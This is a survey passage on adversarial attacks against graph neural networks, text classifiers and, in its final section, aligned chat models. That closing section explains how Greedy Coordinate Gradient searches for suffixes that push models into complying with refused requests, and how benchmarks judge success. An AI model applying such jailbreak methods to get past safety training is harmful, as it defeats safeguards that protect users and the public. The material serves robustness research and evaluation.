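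With two layers, the attacker can change t's class without changing t's edges. Suppose a and b have no neighbours except t. After one round of averaging, t has 0.33, a has 1 and b has −0.5. A second round gives t 0.28, which is class A. If the attacker links a to c, a's first-round value drops from 1 to 0, and t ends up at −0.06, in class B.

Predictions for well-connected nodes are harder to flip. If t had ten neighbours like a and ten like b, the one-layer model's prediction for t would flip only after six such changes.

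The graph convolutional network (GCN), the most commonly tested model in this field, computes weighted averages of this kind and passes them through learned maps. Changing one edge is often enough to flip a GCN's prediction too. Ngo and colleagues ran six published attacks against a GCN trained on Cora, a similar citation network. With a budget of one edge, the attacks flipped between 26% and 32% of the targets.

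### Local and global budgets

The budget for a local attack, which targets a single node, is usually a fixed number of edges or a share of the node's degree (its number of edges), because better-connected nodes take more effort to attack. The budget for a global attack, which targets the whole test set, is a share of all the edges in the graph, and the attacker can make many changes around some nodes and none around others.

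These percentages are easy to misread because a local budget is relative to a node's degree and a global budget is relative to the number of edges in the whole graph. A local budget of 100% is only three edges for a paper with three citation links, while a global budget of 5% is 399 edges on Cora-ML, which has 7,981.

### The fast gradient attack and Nettack

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, used the gradient directly to choose which edges to change. The attacker trains a GCN and computes the derivative of the target's loss with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix, which holds a 1 for each linked pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair. A positive derivative suggests adding the edge, and a negative one suggests deleting it. The attacker ignores impossible moves, such as adding an edge that already exists, and flips the entry with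 the largest remaining derivative. It then recomputes the derivatives on the new graph and repeats the process until the budget runs out. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe a version that needs less computation because it computes the gradient only once.

Gradients can mislead an attacker because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change to an edge, but the attacker has to add or delete the whole edge. In the one-layer toy model, the derivatives predict that adding the edge to c will lower t's average by 0.78 and deleting the edge to a will lower it by 0.56. The actual drops are 0.58 and 0.83, so an attacker who follows the gradient chooses the weaker change.

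A few months earlier, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, had avoided this problem by calculating the effect of each whole flip. Their attack, Nettack, works on a surrogate, a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear step between its layers:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}(\hat A^2 X W)$$

X holds the node features and W the learned weights. Â is the adjacency matrix after linking every node to itself and rescaling the entries by node degree, so multiplying by it twice mixes in everything within two steps. The attacker trains W on the clean graph, keeps it fixed, and tries to maximise

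$$\max_{c \neq c_0}\, [\hat A^2 X W]_{v,c} - [\hat A^2 X W]_{v,c_0}$$

which is the lead of the best wrong class over the original class c₀ for the target v. Once this is positive, the surrogate gets v wrong. The search is greedy, and scores each allowed edge or feature flip by the lead it would produce.

Calculating the exact lead takes little computation because changing one edge alters few entries of Â², and Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry in constant time. The surrogate is linear in the features as long as the competing class stays the same, so the gradient gives the exact effect of changing a feature.

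Nettack's limits on flips are meant to keep the attack inconspicuous. Nobody can check a large graph by eye, so Zügner and colleagues used a statistical test. Node degrees in many networks roughly follow a power law, with many poorly connected nodes and a few very well-connected ones. The test checks whether one power law fits the degrees before and after the attack as well as two separate ones would. The threshold is so strict that two samples from the same power law would fail 95% of the time. For features, which are words in Cora-ML, the attacker may add only words that tend to occur with the node's existing words. Without that rule, the attack added "david" to papers on neural networks. However, the degree test covers the whole graph, so an attack can double the links of one poorly connected node and still pass.

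For each of five random splits of the data, Zügner and colleagues chose 40 targets that the surrogate classified correctly: the ten it was most sure of, the ten it was least sure of, and 20 at random. The budget was the target's degree plus two. They then trained a normal GCN on the altered graph, which makes this a poisoning test, and counted the targets it got right:

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
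|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Nettack on the target itself | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Gradient baseline | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Random edges to other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Nettack through five neighbours | 67% | 62% | 86% |

(Citeseer is another citation network, and PolBlogs is a network of political blogs.)

Choosing the edges well matters, since random edges with the same budget did much less damage. The budget is generous, though. A paper with three links may gain five new ones to papers in another field, and it then arguably no longer belongs to its old class. Being able to change the target directly matters at least as much as choosing edges well. On PolBlogs, Nettack restricted to the target's neighbours did far less damage than random edges attached to the target. An attacker who could see only 10% of the graph still did serious damage by changing the target directly,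 but needed to see about 75% to succeed through its neighbours.

### Gradients through training

Nettack's surrogate is trained once, on the clean graph, so the attack takes no account of how later training will respond to the changes. A full poisoning attack has to solve a problem with two levels:

$$\max_{\hat A \in \Phi(A)} L_{atk}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat A, X)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{train}\big(f_\theta(\hat A, X)\big)$$

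Φ(A) is the set of graphs within the attacker's budget. In the inner problem, the model is trained as usual on the altered graph Â, which here denotes the altered adjacency matrix without rescaling. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses Â. In an evasion attack, θ* is learned from the clean graph and stays fixed, so only the outer problem remains.

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, treated the graph as if it were a setting of the training procedure, like the learning rate. Their attack is known as Metattack. If each training step is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇_θ L_train(θₜ, A), then each step depends on the graph A, and the attacker can carry the derivative along:

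$$\nabla_A \theta_{t+1} = \nabla_A \theta_t - \alpha\, \nabla_A \nabla_\theta L_{train}(\theta_t, A)$$

After training the surrogate for 100 steps, the attacker uses the chain rule to compute how each possible edge affects the trained model's loss. The attacker then adds or removes the edge with the most harmful value of this "meta-gradient", retrains the surrogate from scratch, and repeats. Changing 5% of Cora-ML's edges takes 399 rounds.

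The attacker doesn't know the labels of the test nodes. One option is to maximise the loss on the training nodes, in the hope that a model that fits them badly will do badly elsewhere. The option that mostly worked better was to train a model, let it guess the missing labels, and maximise the loss against those guesses. With 5% of edges changed, GCNs trained on the poisoned graphs had these error rates:

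| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| DICE | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| Gradient that ignores training | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| Metattack with guessed labels | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |

DICE is a random baseline that uses the true labels to delete edges within classes and add edges between them. The comparison with the gradient that ignores training is more informative, because the extra damage comes from following each edge's effect through the training steps.

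The 24.5% error rate is well below Nettack's near-total success, but the attacker here has only about one edge change for every seven nodes. On Citeseer, these changes were enough to make the GCN worse than a simple classifier that ignores the graph.

The poisoned edges do almost all their harm during training. When Zügner and Günnemann trained a GCN on the clean Cora-ML graph and tested it on a version with a quarter of the edges modified, its accuracy fell only from 85% to 83%. A GCN trained on the poisoned graph classified only about half the nodes correctly, even when tested on the clean graph. A strong poisoning attack can therefore be a very weak evasion attack, so testing a model against one gives little information about how it will handle the other.

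It is less clear what makes these particular edges harmful. About 71% of the changes were new edges between nodes of different classes, but DICE also adds edges of that type and has little effect. The attack also isn't close to optimal. When Zügner and Günnemann gave it the true test labels, it did worse on Cora-ML (21.0%) than with guessed labels. When the attacker saw only 30% of the nodes, even with a 10% budget, the GCN's error rate on Citeseer rose only from 28.5% to 28.7%.

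### Fractional edges

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, applied projected gradient descent to graphs by relaxing edge flips to fractional values. The projection subtracts the same amount μ from every value and clips the results to between 0 and 1, with μ chosen to keep their sum within budget. For example, suppose the budget is two flips and a gradient step has produced the values 1.4, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Clipping alone would leave a total of 2.6. Subtracting μ = 0.25 before clipping gives 1, 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to 2.

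After 200 steps, the attacker samples 20 graphs, using the values as flip probabilities, and keeps the most damaging graph within budget. Unlike a greedy attacker, it can reverse an early choice.

Against a fixed GCN on Cora, with 5% of edges changed, the attack raised the error rate from 18.2% to 28.0%. A greedy gradient attack reached 25.2%. Metattack reached only 22.7%, which is unsurprising because it was built to damage training. Xu and colleagues also tested a poisoning version that alternates between updating the edges and retraining the weights. It reached 30.8%, against 29.6% for Metattack, but they warn that their retraining may have produced poor weights. Mujkanovic and colleagues say this alternating method is weaker than reusing the edge changes from an evasion attack. They had more success applying projected gradient descent to Metattack's gradients, a combination they call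 Meta-PGD, which often beat the original greedy version.

### Why the attack loss matters

Maximising cross-entropy often works well enough when attacking a single target, but in a global attack it can waste most of the budget.

The cross-entropy of a node is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. In a two-class problem, a node with p = 0.05 is already misclassified, so lowering p to 0.01 adds 1.61 to the loss without changing the prediction. Lowering another node's p from 0.55 to 0.45 adds only 0.20 but causes a new error. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy will therefore prefer the first change, even though it causes no new error.

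Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, found this pattern in practice. On large graphs the loss often went up during an attack while accuracy stayed where it was. They compared several alternatives, written here in terms of the margin m, the score of the best wrong class minus that of the correct class (so m is positive when the model is wrong):

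- The Carlini–Wagner loss, min(m, 0), gives no credit for nodes that are already wrong. But it rewards progress on a very confident node as much as on a borderline one, so in the worst case the attacker spends everything on confident nodes and flips none.
- Masked cross-entropy is ordinary cross-entropy computed only over nodes that the model still gets right.
- The tanh margin, tanh(m), is steepest at m = 0 and flattens out on both sides, so the attacker concentrates on borderline nodes.

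On PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 nodes, masked cross-entropy roughly doubled the drop in accuracy from a greedy attack but hardly helped projected gradient descent. Under projected gradient descent, a node that has just become misclassified stops contributing to the gradient. The projection then reduces the budget spent on that node, and it drifts back across the decision boundary. The tanh margin loss still rewards pushing a misclassified node further past the boundary, which keeps it misclassified.

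This may also explain why Xu and colleagues saw so little difference between cross-entropy (28.0%) and a Carlini–Wagner loss (27.8%) on Cora, since each loss wastes budget in a different way.

### Attacks on large graphs

Projected gradient descent needs a value for every pair of nodes, which takes about 20 GB of memory for PubMed. For Products, a graph of 2.4 million nodes, the adjacency matrix alone would take 24 TB if stored in full.

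Geisler and colleagues avoided this problem with projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD). The attacker considers only a random block of node pairs. After each gradient step and projection, pairs whose flip probability is still above zero stay in the block, and new random pairs replace the rest. If more than half would stay, the attacker drops those with the lowest probabilities so that at least half the block is new. After a set number of rounds, the attacker stops drawing new pairs, fine-tunes the probabilities and samples a graph as before. Memory use depends on the size of the block rather than the number of possible edges.

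Most node pairs in a large graph never enter the block, but this seems to weaken the attack only slightly. On Cora-ML, with a budget of 10% of edges, PR-BCD cut a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, while projected gradient descent over all pairs cut it to 66.2%. A greedy version of the block method cut it slightly further than either, to 62.2%.

On Products, changing about 2% of the edges lowered accuracy to below 60%, roughly the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges. Geisler and colleagues also ran local attacks on a graph of 111 million papers, using 11 GB of memory. With a budget of a quarter of the target node's degree, the attacks succeeded around 90% of the time against an undefended model built for graphs of that size.

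They conclude that models on large graphs are extremely fragile. With a budget of edge changes equal to a quarter of the target node's degree, PR-BCD flipped the predictions for 92% of targets on arXiv, a citation network with 169,000 nodes, but only 38% on Cora-ML. Part of this large gap could come from the budget, because the same fraction allows more edge changes when targets have more links.

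*Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) combines PR-BCD with gradients computed through training, so that poisoning attacks can scale too. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) uses the same kind of gradients to attack link prediction, where the model predicts missing edges instead of node classes.

In *GOttack*, Alom, Ngo and colleagues (2025) use the graph's structure to narrow the search for edges to change. They count how often each node occupies each position ("orbit") in connected subgraphs of up to five nodes, such as the end of a chain or the centre of a star. They noticed that gradient-based attacks keep choosing nodes from one group, those that most often sit at the far end of chain-like subgraphs. These nodes are remote from most of the graph, so they probably differ in class from the target. GOttack considers only edges between the target and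 this group, and uses Nettack's surrogate loss to choose among them.

Alom and colleagues report that their attack had the highest average misclassification rate over 155 tasks and took about 55% of the fastest rival's time. Their explanation is stronger than the evidence from Metattack supports, since Zügner and Günnemann saw only a slight preference for distant, poorly connected nodes. A 2026 benchmark by much the same team ranks the attacks differently.

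### Changing features

Feature changes generally do less damage than edge changes. In the Nettack experiments, flipping edges changed the surrogate model's loss more than flipping words did, although combining the two worked best.

Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, showed that for a linearised GCN no search is necessary. If the attacker may change any feature of any node, and the squared changes may add up to at most γ, the perturbation that moves the output furthest is

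$$\Delta X^* = \sqrt{\gamma}\; \frac{\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf{1}}{\lVert \tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf{1} \rVert}\; w_1^{\top}$$

D̃ holds the node degrees, counting each node's link to itself, and w₁ is the direction in feature space to which the learned weights respond most strongly. Every node's features therefore change in the same direction, by an amount proportional to the square root of the node's degree.

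A single-target variant, restricted to whole flips of binary features, beat Nettack's feature attack at every budget from one to five flips. With five flips to the target's own features, it succeeded on 23.0% of targets on Cora and 19.5% on Citeseer, compared with 19.5% and 10.5% for Nettack. On Cora, it took about 5 milliseconds per target, compared with 352 for Nettack. Its lead on Cora is seven more successes in 200 trials, so the speed is the more convincing advantage.

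The closed-form attack is optimal only for the linearised model, and only for changing the output, which does not always cause errors. On Cora-ML, where the features are continuous, it lowered a real GCN's accuracy by 57.4 points, compared with 76.2 points for ordinary projected gradient descent.

### Injected nodes and realistic attackers

These edge attacks all assume the attacker can rewire existing nodes. In a node-injection attack, the attacker instead adds new nodes, chooses their features and links them to existing nodes, leaving the original edges unchanged. The budget limits the number of new nodes and usually the number of edges each can have. In the toy example, attaching a new node with the number −2 to t would have the same effect as the edge to c. If the rules allow more extreme features, a new node with −4 would push t down to −0.75.

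In a node-injection attack, the new nodes start with no features or edges, and the attacker searches for both together. Alom and colleagues describe two approaches. Sun and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to decide how to inject nodes for a poisoning attack, and Zou and colleagues (2021) looked for weak points in the graph's structure where they could attach new nodes.

Injection probably fits the most common real attacker, someone who can register fake accounts or post fake reviews but can't edit other people's. Direct attacks fit a person who controls the target. Chen and colleagues describe a sympathetic case, a user who adds and drops friends so that a network-analysis tool will misjudge them. They point out that people can easily manage their own links but know little about ties further away. Attacks through neighbours fit Zügner and colleagues' example of a fraudster who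 has hijacked a few accounts near the target. *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) considers a small set of "bad actors" who can be used against any target by flipping the target's links to them.

It is harder to identify who could realistically carry out a global attack. The attacker would have to add and delete hundreds of edges across the graph, including edges between strangers, which only the platform itself or an intruder in its database could do. *GAIM* (2024) disputes the assumption that an attacker can alter any node at will, since some nodes, such as celebrity accounts, are hard to access. White-box global attacks such as PR-BCD make more sense as a way for defenders to test the worst case for their own model.

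### Nodes with text, and graph transformers

In many real graphs, the nodes carry text, such as abstracts, profiles or product descriptions. An attacker must then write readable text instead of flipping entries in a word list, and the tested model may be a graph neural network, a language model or a mixture of the two. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) proposes an attack, BadGraph, that is meant to work on all of them. This is difficult because the two types of model pick up different patterns from the same graph, and because many language models are available only through a paid interface, so the attacker can't use their gradients.

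Mafi and colleagues leave graph transformers, which replace averaging over neighbours with attention, as an open extension of their method. Their formula depends on each layer multiplying the features by the same fixed matrix Â, whereas attention weights change with the features. An attacker who alters a node's features would therefore also alter how far those features' influence spreads, and the formula could no longer separate the graph from the model's weights.

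## Word and character substitution experiments on text classifiers

A 20-word film review with 50 possible substitutes for each word has about 10³⁴ altered versions, far too many to try. Researchers who attack text classifiers therefore have to decide which versions to allow and how to search them. Changing the allowed versions can affect the attack's success rate more than switching to a different model.

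### The four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, present a software framework that builds any attack of this kind from four parts:

- The goal function tests whether the attack has succeeded. For a classifier, the goal may be any wrong label or one chosen wrong label.
- The transformation generates candidate changes, such as near-synonyms or typing errors.
- The constraints reject candidates that, for example, change too many words, break the grammar or stray too far from the original meaning.
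- The search method picks which candidates to try, and in what order.

The transformation and the constraints together define the perturbation set. The framework includes 16 published attacks, many of which share most of their parts, so a researcher can replace one of an attack's four parts and keep the other three.

### TextFooler on a five-word review

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that uses the model's confidence scores. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a sentiment classifier based on BERT, a Transformer pre-trained to fill in missing words, labels "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence.

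The attacker first deletes each word in turn and records how far the score of the true class falls:

$$I_{w} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

F_Y(X) is the score for the true class Y on the full text X, and the second term is the score without the word w. If deleting w changes the predicted label, the attacker also adds the rise in the new label's score. In an invented example, the score falls from 0.99 to 0.60 without "perfect", to 0.95 without "performance" and to 0.97 without "actor". The importance scores are 0.39, 0.04 and 0.02, so "perfect" ranks first. The attacker doesn't replace "by" and "the", because replacing such words tends to break the grammar.

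Next, the attacker looks up to 50 near neighbours of "perfect" in a set of word vectors designed to place synonyms close together. It rejects any that are a different part of speech, as the noun "perfection" would be. The attacker then puts each remaining candidate into the review and measures how similar the new sentence is to the old one, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector. It discards candidates whose similarity score is below a threshold.

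The attacker then runs the tested model on the remaining candidates. The model labels "Spotless performance by the actor" as negative with 100% confidence, so the attack stops. If several candidates had flipped the label, the attacker would have kept the one with the highest sentence similarity. If none had, the attacker would have kept the swap that lowered the positive score most and moved on to "performance".

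### Gradient flips, predicted words and universal triggers

A white-box attacker can avoid most of these queries. In Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues' *HotFlip* (2017), the attacker represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the letter that is present. The estimated rise in the loss J from replacing letter a with letter b at a given position is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

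One gradient computation gives this estimate for every letter at every position. The fast gradient attack on graphs uses the same shortcut for edges. As in that attack, the estimate can be wrong because the attacker has to replace the whole letter. HotFlip partly compensates with a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising partial attacks at each step instead of only the best one. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label for a story about Soweto from World (57% confidence) to Sci/Tech (95%).

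*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes its substitutes from BERT. It ranks words much as TextFooler does, but replaces each word with a blank marker instead of deleting it. It then runs BERT once on the intact text and takes the most likely predictions at each position. The words stay visible at this stage because, if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT could equally well predict "dog".

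The words BERT predicts usually fit their context, but BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms. For sentiment tasks, Li and colleagues filter out antonyms with a dictionary. They concede that antonyms and unrelated words sometimes remain.

TextFooler, HotFlip and BERT-Attack run a separate search for each input. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for one short string that causes errors when placed in front of any input. As with universal perturbations of images, the attacker optimises one change over many inputs, in this case by minimising the average loss for a chosen wrong class. The search starts from a string such as "the the the". At each step the attacker uses HotFlip's estimate, averaged over a batch of inputs, to propose better words. The search needs white-box access, but afterwards anyone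 can paste the trigger into a text.

### Results on BERT and older models, 2017–2020

These results date from when BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, was a leading text classifier. But later tests still use many of the same attacks and datasets.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-level network trained on AG News, a set of news stories on four topics. Character flips alone succeeded on 98.2% of inputs. When the attack could also insert and delete characters, with a limit of 10% of the characters, it succeeded more than 90% of the time even when the network had to give the wrong answer with 90% confidence. A word-level version, with strict limits on which words could replace which, fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those the model had classified correctly.

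TextFooler and BERT-Attack had much higher success rates at the word level. Li and colleagues compared them on fine-tuned BERT classifiers:

| Dataset (average length) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, TextFooler / BERT-Attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (43 words) | 94.2% | 12.5% / 10.6% | 22.0% / 15.4% | 357 / 213 |
| Yelp reviews (157) | 95.6% | 6.6% / 5.1% | 12.8% / 4.1% | 743 / 273 |
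| IMDB film reviews (215) | 90.9% | 13.6% / 11.4% | 6.1% / 4.4% | 1,134 / 454 |
| Fake news (885) | 97.8% | 19.3% / 15.5% | 11.7% / 1.1% | 4,403 / 1,558 |

Older models did even worse. On IMDB, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network to 0.0% and that of an LSTM, which reads words in sequence, to 0.3%.

BERT-Attack does better in every row, but TextAttack's versions of the two attacks have very different constraints. TextFooler requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.84, measured by the angle between the vectors, which is about 0.88 on the cosine scale used for BERT-Attack. BERT-Attack requires only 0.2. This looser threshold probably doesn't fully explain BERT-Attack's better results, because its finished texts were at least as similar to the originals as TextFooler's on all four datasets.

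TextFooler did better than BERT-Attack on some very short texts. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the model decides whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. When the attackers changed the second sentence, which averages eight words, TextFooler reduced accuracy to 4.0% and BERT-Attack to 7.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that predicting words from context works less well when there is little context.

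Universal triggers were also effective, considering that one string had to work on every input. Wallace and colleagues found that putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews cut an LSTM's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger reduced it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger reduced it to 13%. The researchers excluded sentiment words to rule out trivial triggers such as "amazing".

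On SNLI, adding "nobody" to the second sentence cut accuracy on entailed pairs from about 90% to 0.5% or less on three models, including one that wasn't used to find the trigger. The best triggers for contradictory pairs lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues link this to known biases in the dataset, which models can exploit. But "nobody" may also change the sentence's meaning, so some of the answers counted as errors may be correct.

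Nonsense triggers are easy to spot. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) developed triggers that read more naturally, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) has the same aim. *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals* (2026) applies triggers to large language models and searches for them without feedback from the task. Other researchers search for suffixes that make chat models comply with harmful requests.

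### Measuring how much a text has changed

The simplest measure is the perturbation rate, the share of words changed. It weights all changes equally, so replacing "good" with "bad" counts the same as replacing "film" with "movie".

Sentence-encoder similarity may add less information about meaning than it appears to. Across their classification datasets, Jin and colleagues found that the perturbation rate explained 94% of the variation in average similarity. They took this as evidence that both measures are useful, but it could equally mean that the similarity score largely reflects how many words were changed. They also found the encoder less reliable on texts of ten words or fewer. TextAttack's version of TextFooler skips the similarity check for texts under 15 words, so it would not have checked the five-word review.

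A similarity threshold also allows more change than its value suggests. On AG News, TextFooler's finished texts had an average similarity of only 0.57 to the originals, far below the threshold that each swap had passed. This is probably because the attack, in its published pseudocode, compares each new version with the previous one, so small losses of meaning can add up over several swaps.

*Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared automatic measures with human judgements. Encoder similarity generally matched people's judgements of whether meaning had been preserved. BLEU, which counts overlapping word sequences, matched them less well and gave high scores to some HotFlip outputs that people considered poor paraphrases.

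Grammar is easier to check by machine. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) used a rule-based grammar checker to compare texts before and after attack. Half of TextFooler's outputs had more errors than the originals, including phrases such as "a grates, lanky flick". Across 3,115 texts from TextFooler and a genetic-algorithm attack, the number of plural nouns following "a" or "an" rose from 20 to 294.

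The number of queries measures an attack's efficiency rather than its quality. It matters most for attacks on live services, which may limit or detect repeated requests.

### Fixing the constraints and the search budget

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search and tightened its constraints. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for sentences, values they chose using human ratings of whether the meaning had survived, and rejected any swap that added a grammatical error. The success rate on BERT collapsed:

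| Dataset | Original constraints | Tighter constraints |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The word-similarity threshold caused most of the drop in attack success. Removing it alone raised the success rate on Yelp back to 74.6%, compared with 22.9% after removing the sentence threshold and 5.8% after removing the grammar check.

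Morris and colleagues conclude that BERT is relatively robust to synonym attacks that actually preserve meaning and grammar. This conclusion is fair for the greedy search they used, but such a search can miss successful attacks, so the low success rates are only lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve.

The same experiment reversed an earlier ranking. Jin and colleagues had reported that TextFooler beat the genetic attack, but the two attacks had used different constraints. When both used TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of short film reviews and TextFooler's search on 91.1%. With the tighter constraints, the success rates were 12.0% and 10.6%. The genetic search needed more than 40 times as many queries, so TextFooler's search may still be the better choice for an attacker who pays for each query.

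Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, extended this to more searches and three sets of allowed swaps: neighbours in a word-vector space, synonyms from the WordNet database and words that share a basic unit of meaning in the HowNet database. On a BERT classifier for Yelp reviews, the success rates, with average queries per successful attack in brackets, were:

| Search | Word-vector neighbours | WordNet | HowNet |
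|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, random word order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

Particle swarm optimisation keeps a population of altered texts and moves them towards the best ones found so far. It has the highest success rate in each column, but greedy search with HowNet swaps beats particle swarm optimisation with word-vector neighbours by 45 points and uses a small fraction of the queries. A paper that introduces a new search together with looser swaps could therefore credit the search with a gain that came from the swaps.

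The constraints also affect comparisons between models. With word-vector neighbours, the deletion-ranked search succeeded on 49.1% of reviews against an LSTM and 33.7% against BERT, which makes BERT look clearly more robust. With HowNet swaps, the gap was much smaller, at 95.2% and 91.9%.

Ranking the words matters most to an attacker who may change only a few of them, so a fixed budget can also make this part of the search seem more important. When Jin and colleagues replaced TextFooler's word ranking with a random order and held the share of changed words constant, BERT's robust accuracy on AG News rose from 12.5% to 80.8%. Yoo and colleagues let the random search continue until it had tried every word, and it came within five points of the deletion-ranked search in eight of nine BERT experiments. The exception was Yelp with HowNet swaps.

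### Classifiers built from large language models

A large language model can classify text without any training on the task. As *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes, the researcher gives the model an instruction and a text, then maps its written answer to a label. Older attacks need some adjustment. TextFooler, for example, relies on confidence scores that a written answer may not include.

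*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a group of surrogate models to choose synonym swaps, then sending the altered texts to the tested model. The attacker first swaps more words than the budget allows, then restores the original words where the swaps matter least. Liu and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier transfer attacks, including on large language models. They submit several altered versions of each text and count a success if any one works, so the rate depends partly on how many versions they submit.

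Some recent tests of language models use fairly small ones. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) applies TextFooler and BERT-Attack to BERT, RoBERTa and Flan-T5, which have between 110 and 250 million parameters, so its results are weak evidence about models many times that size.

The HateBench study found that adversarial attacks can significantly reduce hate speech detectors' accuracy on hate speech written by language models. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) replicated it in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. They confirmed the overall findings but judged the original results slightly overestimated because of bias in the datasets. They also found OpenAI's newer moderation model slightly more robust than its predecessor. The detectors tested include commercial services and open models based on BERT, so this is only indirect evidence about classifiers built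 from large language models.

By contrast, *JevAdvBench* (2026) found that classic surface edits barely changed the answers of Jev, a model trained to make decisions with calibrated confidence. Because Jev can answer the same question differently on different runs, the benchmark compares the changes under attack with a noise floor, the amount of change expected without an attack. It attacks only questions that Jev first answered correctly. In its main attacks, the attacker can write the description of the situation on which Jev bases its decision, rather than only swap words.

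## Attack tests on generative language models

Most attack tests of generative language models start from a request the model is trained to refuse, such as one for a phishing email. The attack succeeds if the model complies. Replies are free text with no single correct answer, so a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) decides which ones count as compliance.

The limits on the attacker are also looser than for text classifiers. A word-substitution attack has to preserve the meaning of a text, whereas someone attacking a chatbot may send any input (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, *HarmBench*, 2024). Tests usually limit the number of added tokens, the number of queries or the amount of computing instead.

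### Automated suffix search as a test

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that later benchmarks adopted as a standard test. GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and searches for 20 tokens to append to it.

The search needs a number to minimise. The probability of one particular harmful answer would be a poor choice, because many different answers would do. GCG instead aims for a short opening in which the model agrees and restates the request, and minimises

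$$L(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{*}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

where $x_{1:n}$ is the prompt including the suffix, $x^{*}$ is the chosen opening and H is its length in tokens. Zou and colleagues expected that a model that had begun by agreeing would usually carry on. They made the opening restate the request because a suffix could otherwise succeed by swapping in a harmless request.

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Llama 2, allows about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens. Like HotFlip, GCG uses the gradient to estimate how much each token replacement would lower the loss. At each step, it selects the 256 most promising tokens for each of the 20 positions, draws 512 of these 5,120 replacements at random, runs the model on each resulting suffix and keeps the best one. Optimizing one suffix over 500 steps therefore takes 256,000 runs of the model.

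Small differences in such a search greatly affect how often it succeeds. An older method, AutoPrompt, picks one position at each step and tries replacements only there. Zou and colleagues used GCG and AutoPrompt, with the same number of runs each, to try to make Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, produce exact strings. GCG succeeded on 88% of strings and AutoPrompt on 25%. Two methods that optimise continuous stand-ins for tokens succeeded on none.

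The exact-string test needs no judge, but it shows little about how a model handles ordinary harmful requests. When GCG searched for a separate suffix for each such request, it found one that worked on Llama 2 7B Chat for 56% of them. A single suffix optimised over 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new ones. The separate searches could have found that same suffix, so the 56% probably reflects a weak search more than a robust model.

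The loss is also an imperfect measure of an attack's success. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that a model can produce the whole fixed opening and then refuse. They add that a model that normally agrees in different words is harder to push towards that opening, so it looks more robust than it is.

### HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT

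Early tests often counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists about 30 such phrases, following the first GCG tests. They include apologies, but also "Hello!", "OpenAI" and "illegal". This rule counts gibberish as a success and a detailed harmful answer as a failure if the answer calls the act illegal.

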